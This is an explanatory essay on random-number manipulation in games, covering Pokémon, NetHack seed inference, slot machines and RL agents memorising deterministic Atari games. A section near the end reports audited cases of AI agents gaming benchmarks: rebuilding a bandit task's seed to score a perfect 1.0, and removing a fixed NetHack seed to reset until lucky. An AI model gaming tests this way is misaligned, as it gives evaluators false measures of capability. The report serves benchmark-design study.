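Once the Secret ID is settled, the player can look for a Pokémon worth keeping. The guide uses advance 6,024 of seed 0x61B4, which the game takes 54.456 seconds after launch.

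Billo Guides relies on GRASS, a program that reads the game's memory through a modified console. The player can see the current advance instead of inferring it from a stopwatch, but still has to measure the delay between the press and the encounter. If a press at advance 2,000 creates a Pokémon from advance 2,050, the delay is 50. In the guide's longer example, the delay was 509 to 511. If the player keeps undershooting the target, the delay setting is too large, and lowering it makes the next press later. According to Pokémon Automation's *Macro RNG Manipulation*, players can still do all this by hand.

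### Spending advances in later games

In some later games, players can count harmless actions, as in *Dawn of Sorrow*, instead of hitting an exact moment. In the fourth-generation games *HeartGold* and *SoulSilver*, they can use phone calls. Nexus's *RNG Manipulation Differences in HGSS* describes calling Professor Elm, Youngster Joey or Juggler Irwin to advance the generator or to check whether the game started from the right seed.

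*Sword* and *Shield* (2019) offer far more ways to do it. The games take their starting state from a cryptographically secure generator, so the player can't choose it. But an ordinary, predictable generator produces the Pokémon that wander around the landscape, and a player who has worked out its state can then move it forward. Billo Guides' *Advancing the RNG State* gives approximate rates:

| Action | Advances |
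|---|---|
| Clicking a control stick in the party list | 1 per click |
| Ringing the bicycle bell | 1–2 per ring |
| Closing the main menu | 5–30, depending on nearby characters |
| Standing next to a character | 2,500 a minute |
| Standing in rain | 6,000 a minute |
| Standing in a thunderstorm | 12,000 a minute |
| Moving the console's date forward by a day, with an exploit | Over 16,000 per day when optimised |

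A player with 40,000 advances to go could skip two days for about 32,000, stand in a thunderstorm for about 35 seconds for roughly another 7,000, and make up most of the rest with the bicycle bell and similar actions. The last few advances have to be exact. Opening the main menu pauses the generator, so the player can check its state and then click the stick to move it forward one advance at a time. Closing the menu also uses up random numbers, but a program can predict how many, so the player stops clicking that many advances short of the target. Once the menu closes, the generator is running again, and the player has to trigger the encounter quickly.

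The number of advances can depend on the player's team. Getting on the bicycle advances the generator further when the team has more Pokémon, because the game tries to give each one a memory of the ride. The extra advances stop once they all have that memory.

### Memorised paths in the first generation

The first-generation games have no fixed sequence that a player can look up, because they keep adding the processor's counter to one byte and subtracting it from another. According to Glitch City Wiki, each step in the grass starts an encounter if the first byte is below the area's encounter rate, and the second byte then determines which of ten slots is used. In the *Pokémon Red* source code reconstructed by the group pret, values from 0 to 50 select the first slot, 51 to 101 the second and 102 to 140 the third.

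Speedrunners control the encounter by repeating the same actions each time. *Any% Glitchless (basic)* (Exarion, 2018), a route its author has since marked as outdated, has the player leave the shop in Viridian City, save on a particular tile, reset the console and copy the button presses in a video. At the end of the path, a level 4 Nidoran appears that is strong enough to rely on for most of the run. The recorded inputs also include a perfect ball throw, which catches it without a fight.

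Even a perfect copy sometimes fails. Exarion lists the odds in sixtieths: one for a Rattata in place of the Nidoran, one for no encounter, one for a Nidoran too weak for the run, one for a slightly worse but usable one, and two for a Nidoran that escapes from the ball. The other 54, or 90 percent, give the intended result. The sixtieths come from the game's record of playing time, which counts frames from 0 to 59 and is stored in the save file. Repeating the path from a bad save would therefore fail the same way, and Exarion tells runners to save again for a new chance.

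The route uses similar paths to get a Paras in the cave Mt. Moon, which works 54 times in 60, and to solve a gym's rubbish-bin puzzle, which works 57 times in 60. If the three outcomes are independent, a runner who makes every press correctly gets all three about 77 percent of the time.

The starting state includes more than the tile the player saves on. In the thread *Pokemon Red lv4 Nido Manip*, a beginner copied the inputs and position but never got the Nidoran. Someone compared the videos and noticed a townsperson moving differently, apparently because the beginner had walked too far left before saving. The advice was to enter and leave the shop, return to the tile and save there.

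In *Pokémon Yellow*, runners use the same technique to get a strong Nidoran or to cross Mt. Moon without any encounters. The game's leaderboard has a Classic category that bans manipulation, according to *FAQ Pokemon Yellow any% Glitchless*.

An older technique needs no reset. Since the game adds the counter to one byte and subtracts almost the same value from the other, their sum changes slowly. Suppose the encounter rate is 25 and the sum is 130. An encounter can start only if the added byte is between 0 and 24, so the subtracted byte must be between 106 and 130. All of those values belong to the third slot, which normally comes up only 15 percent of the time. The player walks in the grass only while the sum is in a useful range. The game never shows the sum, but the player can estimate it from the last encounter. If that encounter came from the third slot at the same encounter rate, the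 sum was between 102 and 164 at that moment.

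## Working out a hidden seed from what the program shows

Players of *Emerald* know the seed because it is always 0, and emulator users can read the generator's state from memory. On a public game server, the state is stored out of players' reach, so they see only results. **State inference** means using those results to rule out every possible seed except one. It requires the generator's rule, a list of possible seeds and enough observations. A program computes what the game would have shown for each seed and eliminates those that don't match what the player saw. Pokémon players do this on a small scale when they use a caught creature's nature and stats to find out which frame they hit.

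### How much the player has to see

A 32-bit seed has 2^32 possible values, about 4.29 billion. If only half of the seeds would have produced an observed result, that result rules out the other half. Narrowing 2^32 seeds to one takes 32 such halvings, or 32 **bits** of information. In general, a result with probability p gives log2(1/p) bits, so each roll of a 20-sided die gives log2(20), or about 4.3 bits.

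In practice, the player needs a little more than 32 bits because a wrong seed can fit the observations by luck. After b bits, the average number of wrong seeds that still fit is

2^32 × 2^(−b)

After the program's output has given 32 bits of information, about one wrong seed still matches on average. Each further bit halves that number, so at 42 bits the chance that any wrong seed still matches is about 1 in 1,000.

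| What the player sees | Average bits each time | Observations for 32 bits | Observations for 42 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An amount of gold from 1 to 1,000 | 10.0 | 4 | 5 |
| A roll of a 20-sided die | 4.3 | 8 | 10 |
| A coin flip | 1.0 | 32 | 42 |
| Whether a 70 percent attack hits | 0.88 | 37 | 48 |
| Whether an attack is a 1 in 16 critical hit | 0.34 | 95 | 125 |

Watching for critical hits is an inefficient way to work out the seed. Each one gives 4 bits of information about it, but most attacks are ordinary and give less than a tenth of a bit each.

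The table assumes that the player knows which draw produced each result. If the game may have drawn 0 to 15 hidden numbers between two results, the program has to try 16 possibilities for every seed, which cancels 4 bits of observation. Hidden draws are a serious obstacle in a game where monsters move unseen.

A player needs less evidence to identify the seed when fewer seeds are possible. If a game takes its seed from a clock that counts seconds, and the player knows the hour in which it started, there are only 3,600 possible seeds. About 22 bits of evidence then reduce the chance that any wrong seed still fits to 1 in 1,000.

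### NetHack and the server's clock

Many *NetHack* players use public servers such as nethack.alt.org, where they cannot alter the program or bring a dead character back. They therefore value a win on a server more than one on their own computer. TAEB's *Predicting and controlling NetHack's randomness*, a 2009 post on the site of a *NetHack*-playing program, describes how players got around these restrictions. NetHackWiki's *Random number generator* identifies the post's author as Sartak.

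*NetHack* used the current time, in seconds since the start of 1970, as its seed. Two games that began in the same second with the same kind of character therefore had the same first level and the same starting attributes. Sartak modified a local copy of the game to accept any starting time and generated thousands of first levels, until one contained a wand of wishing, among the most powerful items in the game. Sartak then started a game on the server at the second that produced that level. Sartak did this three times in one day and killed the character each time by kicking the wand, since the point was only to demonstrate the flaw.

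The hard part was the timing, because the server's clock could differ from Sartak's by seconds or even minutes. Sartak solved this with state inference, by starting a game on the server, noting the time, and generating local games for that second and the seconds around it until one had the same map and attributes. If the clocks differ by at most ten minutes, there are only 1,201 seeds to try, and a single starting map contains far more than the 20 or so bits needed to tell them apart reliably.

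A player with the right seed can also learn things that the server hasn't shown yet. Another player, switch, once asked Sartak to start a game and wait, then ran the same seed locally and told Sartak that the gold in the far corner of the room came to 70 pieces. Someone who plays a modified local copy alongside the server game can see the whole map and the true identity of every unidentified item.

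### Adeon's exploit and periodic reseeding

One of the server's administrators, paxed, stopped the clock trick by giving each game an unpredictable seed. According to NetHackWiki, the seed came from /dev/urandom, the operating system's source of random numbers. But the number of possible seeds was still limited, and a player called Adeon showed that players could identify a game's seed from what happened in the game. Adeon's recordings date from 28 February 2009.

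During an ordinary turn, *NetHack* uses an unknown quantity of random numbers on things like monster movement. Adeon therefore used actions that produce a visible random effect without taking any game time. Each of these actions uses a known quantity of random numbers, so a program can match the effects against possible seeds without guessing at random numbers used out of view.

The same actions also let Adeon control the game's random outcomes. Drinking from a fountain occasionally grants a wish for almost any item. Once Adeon knew the state, a program could work out how many numbers to discard so that the next drink would grant a wish. Repeating this gave the player as many wishes as they wanted.

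The post proposed replacing the seed after every hundred or so random numbers, and according to an update dated 3 March, paxed had done this. The new seeds had to come from a source of true randomness, such as small timing variations in the hardware, because players could infer a predictable series of seeds in the same way. The server couldn't use true randomness for every number because computers collected it slowly, and about fifty people playing at once would have used it up.

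Periodic reseeding works because the player sees few of the draws, the search takes time, and a player who finds the seed can use only what remains of the current hundred draws. Each result is just as informative as it would be without reseeding, and a hundred draws could easily supply 32 bits if the player saw all of them. Reseeding also doesn't change the player's inputs, unlike some of the noise that researchers add to training games.

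NetHackWiki says that the server switched to unpredictable seeds because of Adeon's exploit, but the 2009 post says that Adeon's method worked even though the server already used them. The post is more likely to be right, since its author knew the people involved and wrote it within days of the events.

A generator with a far longer period would not have helped much against Adeon's kind of search, which depends on how many seeds there are. A generator with an enormous period and a 32-bit seed has the same weakness. NetHackWiki nevertheless lists the generator's short period, which it gives as about 4 billion numbers, as another cause and recommends generators with a far longer one.

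### The SWAGGINZZZ run

About ten years later, a team used the same idea to win a whole game on nethack.alt.org. *SWAGGINZZZ* (Pellsson and colleagues, 2019) describes the game, which is named after its character and took 7 minutes and 15 seconds and 2,087 turns. The team set the server's records for fastest time and fewest turns. It also wanted the record for highest score, but gave up on it because it would have needed about 2,000 more wishes and a large amount of extra input to the server.

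The server started each game from one of 2^32 seeds. The team identified the seed from the character's starting inventory and attributes. They chose the Tourist because it starts with an unusual number of random things: between 1 and 1,000 gold pieces, a random number of darts, six kinds of food, a camera with a random number of charges, and random attributes. If every amount of gold is equally likely, the gold alone narrows the 4.29 billion seeds to about 4.3 million. The team found that adding the darts, food, camera and attributes was enough to identify the seed.

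Starting a local game with every seed until one matched would have taken weeks on average, too long for a record attempt. The team instead generated the starting inventory for every seed beforehand, using several computers, including rented machines with 72 processor cores. They reduced each inventory to a short code and stored the codes in a sorted table of about 100 GB, or roughly 23 bytes per seed. A program can search a sorted table by repeatedly checking the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain the answer, which takes at most 32 steps for 2^32 entries. The table covered only neutral human female Tourists, so the team always had to play one.

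The next step was to reach a fountain next to a wall. A member of the team played the first turns on a local copy with the same seed, where they could try again if the character died. Meanwhile the character on the server stood still for about six minutes, because *NetHack* advances only when the player acts. The local character needed the wall because walking into it advances the generator without using a turn.

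From the fountain, a program played alone. It was a modified copy of *NetHack*, and it divided the rest of the game into phases, such as getting one wish:

1. The program runs until the game waits for a key.
2. It then makes a duplicate of itself with *fork*, a standard Unix function that copies a running program.
3. The duplicate tries to complete the phase.
4. If it fails, it shuts down. The original advances the generator once and makes another duplicate.
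5. When a duplicate succeeds, it passes its inputs to the original, which repeats them and moves on to the next phase.

This is the savestate loop of a tool-assisted run, with duplicates in place of savestates. It keeps the program's logic simple. In one late level, the program makes a fixed series of jumps towards the altar and kills the priest there, without reacting to anything on the way. It keeps the attempt only if it ends up with the amulet. Nearly every attempt fails, but a modern processor can run a great many quickly.

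### What broke the prediction

The plan worked only as long as the local copy used the same random numbers as the server. Sometimes the team's own mistakes made the two diverge. For example, to decide which finger to put a ring on, the program called one of the game's existing functions, which used up a random number as a side effect. Pellsson and colleagues eventually forbade such calls.

Other differences came from information outside the generator. *NetHack* has rooms full of ants, and the kind of ant depends on the second in which the game started. When the program's route included one of these rooms, the replay matched only about one time in three. In the Valley of the Dead, the game names some corpses after former players in the server's records. The local copy had no such records, so it used one random number fewer, and every later prediction was off by one.

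When the two games stopped matching, the team saved and quit to avoid making other players suspicious. They report going through many characters this way.

### Why reseeding did not prevent the run

Periodic reseeding should have stopped this attack, because one new seed from a truly random source would have made the local copy useless. A game of more than 2,000 turns uses far more than a hundred random numbers, so the server can't have been reseeding periodically during the run. NetHackWiki describes periodic reseeding under version 3.4.3 of the game and the run under version 3.6.1, so the server's change most likely didn't carry over to the newer version, though nobody involved says so directly.

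The server still chose a new seed whenever a player loaded a saved game. This defeated the team's original plan to start a game, find its seed, save, and work out a perfect route at leisure. The new seed didn't matter to a player who finished in one sitting, because almost no game time passed while the character stood still.

Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) report in *The NetHack Learning Environment* that the manipulation behind the run no longer works in newer versions of *NetHack*.

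### Choosing the seed instead of finding it

In a tool-assisted run, the player can set the clock. *Submission #5085* (dwangoAC, 2016) describes a run of the DOS version by dwangoAC, ais523 and ChrisS67 that starts at 00:13:02 on Friday 13 November 2015. That start time gives the seed 1,447,373,582.

The seed mattered because it determines several things before the player can act. This one produces a 45-level dungeon, the shortest possible. It also makes two important rings edible, so the character can keep their powers without wearing them. Before this run, TASVideos' *Interesting DOS NetHack random seeds list* recorded a search in which volunteers ran scripts to look for a useful starting inventory.

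*NetHack* is harder on Friday the 13th and at a new moon, and undead monsters are most dangerous just after midnight. The players wanted the hardest conditions, so they chose the first suitable date after their version was released. Starting in the hour after midnight left only the minutes and seconds to vary, which gave them at most 3,600 seeds. On the TASVideos forum, eternaljwh suggested that the clock would eventually overflow and so reach every possible seed, but a member of the team doubted that DOS would work properly after 2038.

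After the start, the players manipulate luck mostly by walking the character into walls, up to 750 times a second. According to dwangoAC, each attempt draws a random number to decide whether the character's feet wear away any writing on the floor. Usually there is no writing, so the draw has no other effect. The game creates each level when the player first enters it, so a few steps into a wall before taking the stairs can change the whole next level. On turn 17, the players used this to get a large shop that sold all the rings they needed.

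The players also had to account for information from outside the generator. They turned off the game's mail option because that option made the random numbers depend slightly on how many keys they had pressed. The phase of the moon could put the recording out of step if someone played it back on the wrong day.

The DOS run finishes in 2,071 turns, only 16 fewer than SWAGGINZZZ, whose players used a server they could not pause or rewind. The comparison slightly favors SWAGGINZZZ because the DOS run prioritized pressing few keys. According to dwangoAC, the DOS run's official time of 1 minute and 27 seconds is wrong, and he expected the true time to be under ten minutes.

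Some players avoid working out the seed by playing a known one. NetHackWiki lists a win by a player called nht in *UnNetHack*, a NetHack variant. The win took 363 turns and 16 seconds, and combined a set seed with a known bug.

### Seeds in the NetHack Learning Environment

Researchers who train learning programs on *NetHack* need some control over the seed to repeat an experiment. Küttler and colleagues built the NetHack Learning Environment on version 3.6.6 and added functions for setting the seed. According to the project's page, *NetHack Learning Environment (NLE)*, the current release uses version 3.6.7 and creates a new dungeon at every reset.

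Küttler and colleagues changed the seed after every training episode in their main experiments. They also trained agents on limited sets of seeds and tested them on 100 others. Agents trained on only a few seeds scored well on those dungeons but poorly on new ones. The gap was narrow with at least 1,000 training seeds, which suggests there were too many dungeons to memorise.

For published results, they ask researchers to report the average score over 1,000 episodes on randomly chosen seeds the agent has never seen. Their rules allow anything during training but forbid manipulating the generator or reloading earlier positions during the test. Enforcement depends on the researcher noticing violations.

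The environment also subtracts 0.001 from the reward for any action that doesn't advance the game's clock, such as walking into a wall. This penalty alone does little to deter manipulation. Reaching the stairs in one task earns 100 points, so even 500 steps into a wall would reduce the reward by only half a point. That task's limit of 1,000 actions is a stronger restriction, because those steps would use up half of it.

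### The slot machines

*Predicting a Slot Machine's PRNG*, by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, quotes a 2017 Wired report on a group that predicted the results of certain older slot machines. The group already knew the formula that a particular model used. A player recorded about two dozen spins, and analysts elsewhere compared them with the formula to work out where the machine was in its sequence. They then signaled the player when to press, sending each signal about a quarter of a second early to allow for the player's reaction time.

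Two dozen spins would reliably identify a 32-bit seed if each supplied about 1.8 bits, and a screen full of symbols normally contains much more. The formula was harder to get than the data. The player couldn't advance the machine's generator, as a *NetHack* player can at a fountain, but could wait. According to a later Wired story quoted in Schneier's *Hacking Slot Machines by Reverse-Engineering the Random Number Generators* (2017), the group looked for brief moments when the odds turned against the house. Riverfront Times' *How St. Louis Casinos Busted a Russian Crime Ring Targeting Slot Machines* links the method to a man filmed by a local casino in June 2014.

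All these accounts draw on Wired's reporting, so they don't confirm one another. The manufacturer Aristocrat told Wired that it had been unable to find defects in the games and its machines met strict regulatory standards. This is consistent with the story, because a generator with the correct odds can still be predictable. According to Boing Boing (2017), newer machines use encryption to protect their generators, but most casinos can't afford to replace older machines that customers still like, so they accept occasional losses.

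### An agent that rebuilt a test's random numbers

A program that tests AI systems can have the same weakness. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audits 2,385 recorded runs on 15 benchmarks for high scores that the AI agent earned by a shortcut. One example is a **bandit** task. In each round, the agent sees numbers describing the situation (the context) and chooses one of several options (arms). Hidden parameters determine how well each arm is rewarded in each context. A good agent has to balance trying unfamiliar arms against using those that have given high rewards.

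The test program generated its random numbers from a seed that it received as a visible setting. One agent assumed that the seed was 42. Another tried about 200,000 seeds, generating the first round for each one and comparing it with the context that the test had shown. When the numbers agreed to within 10^−12, the agent had found the seed. It could then generate the hidden parameters and choose the best arm in every round. The score rose from about 0.4, which an honest strategy earns, to a perfect 1.0.

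The match was practically certain to be correct. If a context number is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a wrong seed matches it to that precision about twice in a trillion tries, so the chance of a false match among 200,000 seeds is less than one in a million. Even with all 2^32 seeds on the list, the chance would be less than 1 percent with a single number, and a context usually contains several.

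The example shows that an agent can do this, but gives little evidence of how often agents do. Shao and colleagues constructed it to test their audit method, and found no misleading scores among 139 ordinary runs on the same family of tasks. In the part of the audit with complete coverage, predictable generators accounted for only 7 of 352 misleading runs. Such cases may be easy to miss, however. In the constructed example, the agent's code opened no private files and looked like an ordinary, successful bandit strategy. The main clue was that it created a random number generator hundreds of thousands of times.

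Shao and colleagues also list two cases that the developers of another benchmark, EdgeBench, found while building it. In a walking task, an agent worked out the seed that the judge kept reusing and optimised its program for it. In a *NetHack* task, the agent instead removed the fixed seed, so that every game was different, and made 311 attempts to get an unusually lucky result. On average, the best of 311 independent attempts beats about 99.7 percent of single games. This method amounts to resetting until lucky and requires no knowledge of the generator.

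### The bandit and NetHack compared

| | SWAGGINZZZ | Bandit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Starting inventory and attributes | Context numbers in the first round |
| Searched | All 2^32 seeds, before the game | About 200,000 seeds, after seeing the first round |
| Controlled | Which random numbers later events used | Only its choice of arm |
| Had to predict | Every draw until the end of the game | The hidden parameters |

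A *NetHack* player sees only items and small whole numbers, so Pellsson and colleagues had to combine many of them. The bandit agent needed only one number because the test printed its context with so many digits. Rounding the context would make each number less informative, but the agent could compensate by using more numbers or more rounds.

The searches differed mainly in size. If testing 200,000 seeds takes one minute, testing all 2^32 takes about 15 days on one processor, or less than four hours on a hundred. A test designer who only replaced a small seed with an unpredictable 32-bit one would leave the agent with a slow but feasible search, as the *NetHack* server did in 2009. Shao and colleagues recommend taking seeds from a cryptographic source that the agent can't search through. The size of the seed matters as much as its source. For 64-bit seeds, a table like the *NetHack* team's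 would take up about 430 million terabytes.

The *NetHack* program could change the random numbers by walking into a wall, but the bandit agent had no way to change them. The agent needed less control, though, because the hidden parameters stayed the same throughout the task and it had to be right about the generator only once. The *NetHack* program had to stay synchronized with the game's generator for more than 2,000 turns, and one unexpected corpse name could ruin the game.

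For the same reason, periodic reseeding would protect *NetHack* better than it would protect the bandit task. A new seed halfway through a *NetHack* game makes future wishes and fights unpredictable. If the bandit task changed its seed after the first round, the agent would still know the best arm, because the task had already drawn the hidden parameters from the old seed. To prevent this, the task would have to draw them from a separate seed unrelated to anything the agent sees.

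## Fixed input sequences and the agents that memorise them

The bandit agent got its perfect score by searching about 200,000 seeds for the one its test used. A learning program can also exploit a deterministic game without looking for the seed. It only has to try many input sequences and keep the ones that score well, because a sequence that worked once will work again from the same start.

Researchers usually train such programs by **reinforcement learning**. The program, called an agent, plays the same game repeatedly. At each step it receives an observation, normally the picture on the screen, and chooses an action, such as pressing a button. Some actions earn a reward, a number such as the points scored. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its **policy**. At first the agent presses buttons roughly at random. Training then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. One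 playthrough, up to the end of the game or a time limit, is an **episode**.

In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, a very large formula whose numbers change during training. Deep Q-Networks (DQN) train the network to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probability of each action directly, in small steps.

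### Playing with and without looking

An **open-loop policy** is a sequence of inputs fixed in advance. For example, it might press jump on frame 300 whether or not there is a gap. A **closed-loop policy** chooses each input based on what it currently observes, so it can jump when it nears a gap.

A tool-assisted recording is open-loop, because playback sends the same button presses regardless of what happens in the game. Its author looked at the screen thousands of times while making it, so a sequence can be found using feedback even though it is played back without any.

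Human runners mix open-loop and closed-loop play. A Pokémon player who presses A when the timer runs out is playing open-loop for that one press. The *Shin Megami Tensei II* runner follows a script but uses the first encounter to check that it is working. The *Super Mario RPG* runner plays closed-loop when reading a flowchart to find out which arrangement of doors came up. People can't stay open-loop for long. As *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) points out, a human cannot reliably act in sync with a particular frame, so the player makes small errors and has to look at the screen to correct them.

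A trained network that receives the screen is closed-loop by construction, but in a deterministic game it can still play the same fixed input sequence every time. If the network always picks the same button for the same screen, and the game always starts in the same state, then the first press is always the same. That press always leads to the same second screen, which leads to the same second press, and so on to the end. Playing back a recording of the presses without the network would give exactly the same score.

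For every closed-loop policy in a deterministic game, there is an open-loop one that scores at least as well. If the policy is partly random, its average score is taken over many input sequences, and at least one of those sequences must score at least the average. Even a high score in such a game therefore can't show whether the player learned the game or memorised a path through it.

A network that has learned to jump at gaps will still jump if a gap arrives slightly late, but a network that has learned one path has practised only on the screens along that path and may do almost anything on any other screen. Although it looks at the screen at every step, it is in effect replaying a recording, using each screen to look up the next input.

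| Player | What decides the next input | After a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-assisted recording | Place in the file | Carries on regardless |
| Runner with a stopwatch | The timer | Sees the result and tries again |
| Runner with a script and checks | The script, plus a few things to look for | Notices at the next check |
| Network that learned one path | The screen, which is always the same | Unreliable |
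| Network that learned the game | The screen | Adapts |

This has happened to real networks. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reproduces results from Hausknecht and Stone on 61 Atari games. Hausknecht and Stone tested networks evolved in deterministic games by adding small random disturbances, and the scores fell sharply. Networks trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but held up better when disturbed.

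### Why a deterministic game can look random

The Arcade Learning Environment lets programs play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console, in an emulator. In its original form, almost every game started in the same state each time, and the same actions always led to the same outcome.

The games' programmers had not intended this. Hausknecht and Stone, in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that the games commonly used a linear feedback shift register, a generator that shifts its bits by one place and computes the new bit from some of the old ones. The seed had to be stored in the cartridge's fixed contents, so programmers added variety by advancing the generator once per frame, including on the title screen. People start playing after an unpredictable delay, so the generator was in a different state every time. Other games got their variety from the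 player's actions. An agent in an emulator has no variable delay at the title screen, so it gets the same random numbers in every episode.

The agent can't see this, however. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) note in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* that a single frame does not determine the state of the game. For example, a still image of a ball doesn't show which way it is moving. Researchers therefore usually give the agent the last four frames, which show the ball's direction but not the generator's state or a hidden timer. The agent may press the same button in two positions that look identical and see the enemy go left once and right the other time. To the agent, the enemy seems to move at random.

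Kaiser and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a network to predict a game's next picture. In *Kung Fu Master*, the screen looks the same each time the player clears it of opponents, but different opponents then appear. A network that can give only one prediction for each input cannot predict them all correctly. They got better pictures from a network that could produce several continuations, even though the game itself never had more than one.

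The full list of inputs since the start of the episode identifies the state, but nothing on the screen does. An agent could therefore ignore the screen and keep track of its own inputs.

### The Brute

In 2015, Bellemare and colleagues built the Brute, an agent that memorises input sequences, and Machado and colleagues describe it in full. It defines its current position as everything that has happened since the start of the episode, so two identical screens count as separate positions if different inputs led to them. These histories form a tree whose root is the start of the game, and each action leads along a branch to a new node.

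The Brute plays and learns like this:

1. Starting from the root, it takes the best-known action at each node. Occasionally it takes a random one instead.
2. It records the reward and the new node that each action led to. Because the game is deterministic, one try shows what an action does at that node for good.
3. At the end of the episode it works backwards along the path it has just played. The value of each action is the reward it gave plus the value of the best-known action at the node after it.
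4. In the next episode it follows the path that now has the highest total.

The Brute counts actions it has never tried as minus infinity, so every other value in the tree is a score it has reached. If the best path so far is worth 450 points and a random press partway through leads to 400, the Brute goes back to the old path. If the press leads to 500, the new path replaces the old one. The best score never goes down, as with a maker of tool-assisted runs who keeps a savestate only after an improvement.

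Random presses are rare. In the experiments, the chance of one at any node was 0.005 divided by the logarithm of the number of earlier visits plus two, or about 0.7 percent on the first visit and 0.07 percent after a thousand. A five-minute episode has 3,600 decisions, so the Brute makes two or three random presses on a path it has followed many times. After the first one that takes it somewhere new, it knows nothing about any of its options and presses buttons at random until the episode ends. Most episodes are therefore an exact replay up to some point and random play after it.

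Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN and Sarsa(λ), a simpler learner that bases its estimates on hand-designed descriptions of the shapes on the screen. Each agent played 50 million frames, or almost ten days at normal speed. The figures are average scores over the last 100 episodes.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 4,173 | 3,501 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 723 | 673 |
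| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 2,098 | 4,687 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 1,340 | 1,397 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 32.1 | 32.2 |

An agent that chooses its actions without using the picture averaged about twice DQN's score in two of the five games. These averages understate what it had found, since they include episodes that a random press spoiled.

The Brute hardly scored in *Freeway*, where the player walks a chicken up across a busy road and gets a point only at the far side. DQN can learn that pressing up is good nearly everywhere, but the Brute has to learn this separately at every node, and random play rarely gets the chicken across because the presses up and down mostly cancel out. Probably for the same reason, the Brute did better in games where points come often enough for the path to grow a little at a time.

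Under a different scoring procedure, Bellemare and colleagues reported in 2015 that the Brute beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 games. The learning methods it beat are long out of date. The result also reflects the test more than the Brute's ability, since the Brute does far worse once the platform adds sticky actions, a form of noise that sometimes repeats the previous input.

### Building a sequence one action at a time

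Whereas the Brute improves a whole sequence of actions by accident, a later algorithm, GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), builds one systematically. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) used GORP in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* to study why deep reinforcement learning works in some games and fails in others. They chose deterministic tasks partly because a learner can solve them with a sequence of actions, without having to cope with unfamiliar situations.

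Their collection has 155 tasks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from a set of computer-generated games called Procgen, and 33 small grid worlds. They shortened the tasks to between 10 and 200 steps so that a program could list every state the game can reach.

In its simplest form, GORP tries each possible first action repeatedly, finishing the episode with random presses each time, and keeps the one with the highest average score. It then replays that action, tests every possible second action in the same way, and continues to the end of the episode. For harder tasks, it compares short sequences of k actions instead of single ones.

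The cost is easy to work out. A task with T steps and A possible actions has T positions to fill. At each one, GORP tries A^k combinations, m times each, and every try takes T steps:

total steps = T × A^k × m × T

With 50 steps and three actions, comparing single actions with 100 tries each takes 50 × 3 × 100 × 50 = 750,000 steps. A learner that had to find the one winning sequence among all possible ones would try about half of them on average, which takes around 10^25 steps.

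GORP can do so much better because an action that puts the player in a good position usually also leads to a better average score when the rest of the game is played at random. In 104 of the 155 tasks, always choosing the action with the best average score under random play gives the best possible sequence. PPO found the best possible sequence in 80 of those 104 tasks but in only 15 of the other 51.

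GORP found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the tasks. In deterministic versions of seven full-length Atari games, it beat both DQN and PPO in two and one of them in three more. An algorithm that outputs only a list of presses can therefore perform as well as networks that take the screen as input. This doesn't show that the networks were memorising, since a network can reach the same score by learning the game.

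Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ran the same 155 tasks with sticky actions in a sequel, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. GORP solved only 26. It has to return to exactly the same position to compare actions there, and with noise it may never reach that position again. The 26 it solved were presumably tasks in which a repeated press does little harm. The new algorithm, SQIRL, keeps the random play but trains a neural network to predict the score from the screen, which makes it closed-loop. SQIRL solved 69 tasks, DQN 76 and PPO 96.

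### A Frogger search from 2025

Researchers still rediscover this idea by accident. Li, Hao and Fulop (2025), in *Frog Soup*, wanted to know how hard it is to memorise a path through *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses five lanes of traffic and then a river on logs and turtles, earning a point for each row forward. They wrote a depth-first search, which copies the game at every frame, follows one choice of action as far as it can, and backs up to the latest untried choice when the frog dies. They later found that Machado and colleagues had already described a similar method, called the Brute. Unlike their search, the Brute never copies the game and always starts again from the beginning.

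The search reached 8 points, across the road and two rows into the river, within 35 simulated steps and 90 seconds. The ninth point took at least 1,320 more steps and 23 minutes. The search for the tenth ran out of memory.

Depth-first search slows down like this because it changes the most recent choices first. If the frog is on the wrong log because of a choice ten steps earlier, the search may have to go through up to 5^10 continuations, nearly ten million, before it gets back to that choice. The program was also slow, at about one step a second, and Li and colleagues had not tried to optimise it. The limit of nine points is therefore weak evidence of how good a path a better search could find.

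Li and colleagues estimate that memorising such a path would earn 32 to 36 points over four lives. They also had o3-mini, an OpenAI language model from early 2025, play the game from a text list of the objects on the screen. Its best total was 45 points over five lives, or 9 a life, about the same as the memorised path. A moderate score on this game therefore did not show that the player could react to traffic.

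### Agents in Pokémon Red

In Pokémon, an agent could also use memorisation to exploit a generator that responds to the player's buttons. In 2023, the programmer Peter Whidden used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play *Pokémon Red* in an emulator. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, the agent trained for 50,000 hours and learned to explore and beat the first gym leader, but could not find its way through the cave at Mt. Moon. It also kept buying Magikarp, a nearly useless Pokémon.

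Whidden's video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has a chapter of a little over a minute called "RNG manipulation", and one viewer commented with amazement on the AI "discovering" the technique. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), which Whidden co-wrote, cites the video when explaining how this could work. The game's random numbers depend on the player's input, so an agent that always makes the same presses always gets the same results. It could learn a series of presses that leads to a strong Pokémon and catches it on the first try. Human speedrunners do the same with Exarion's route.

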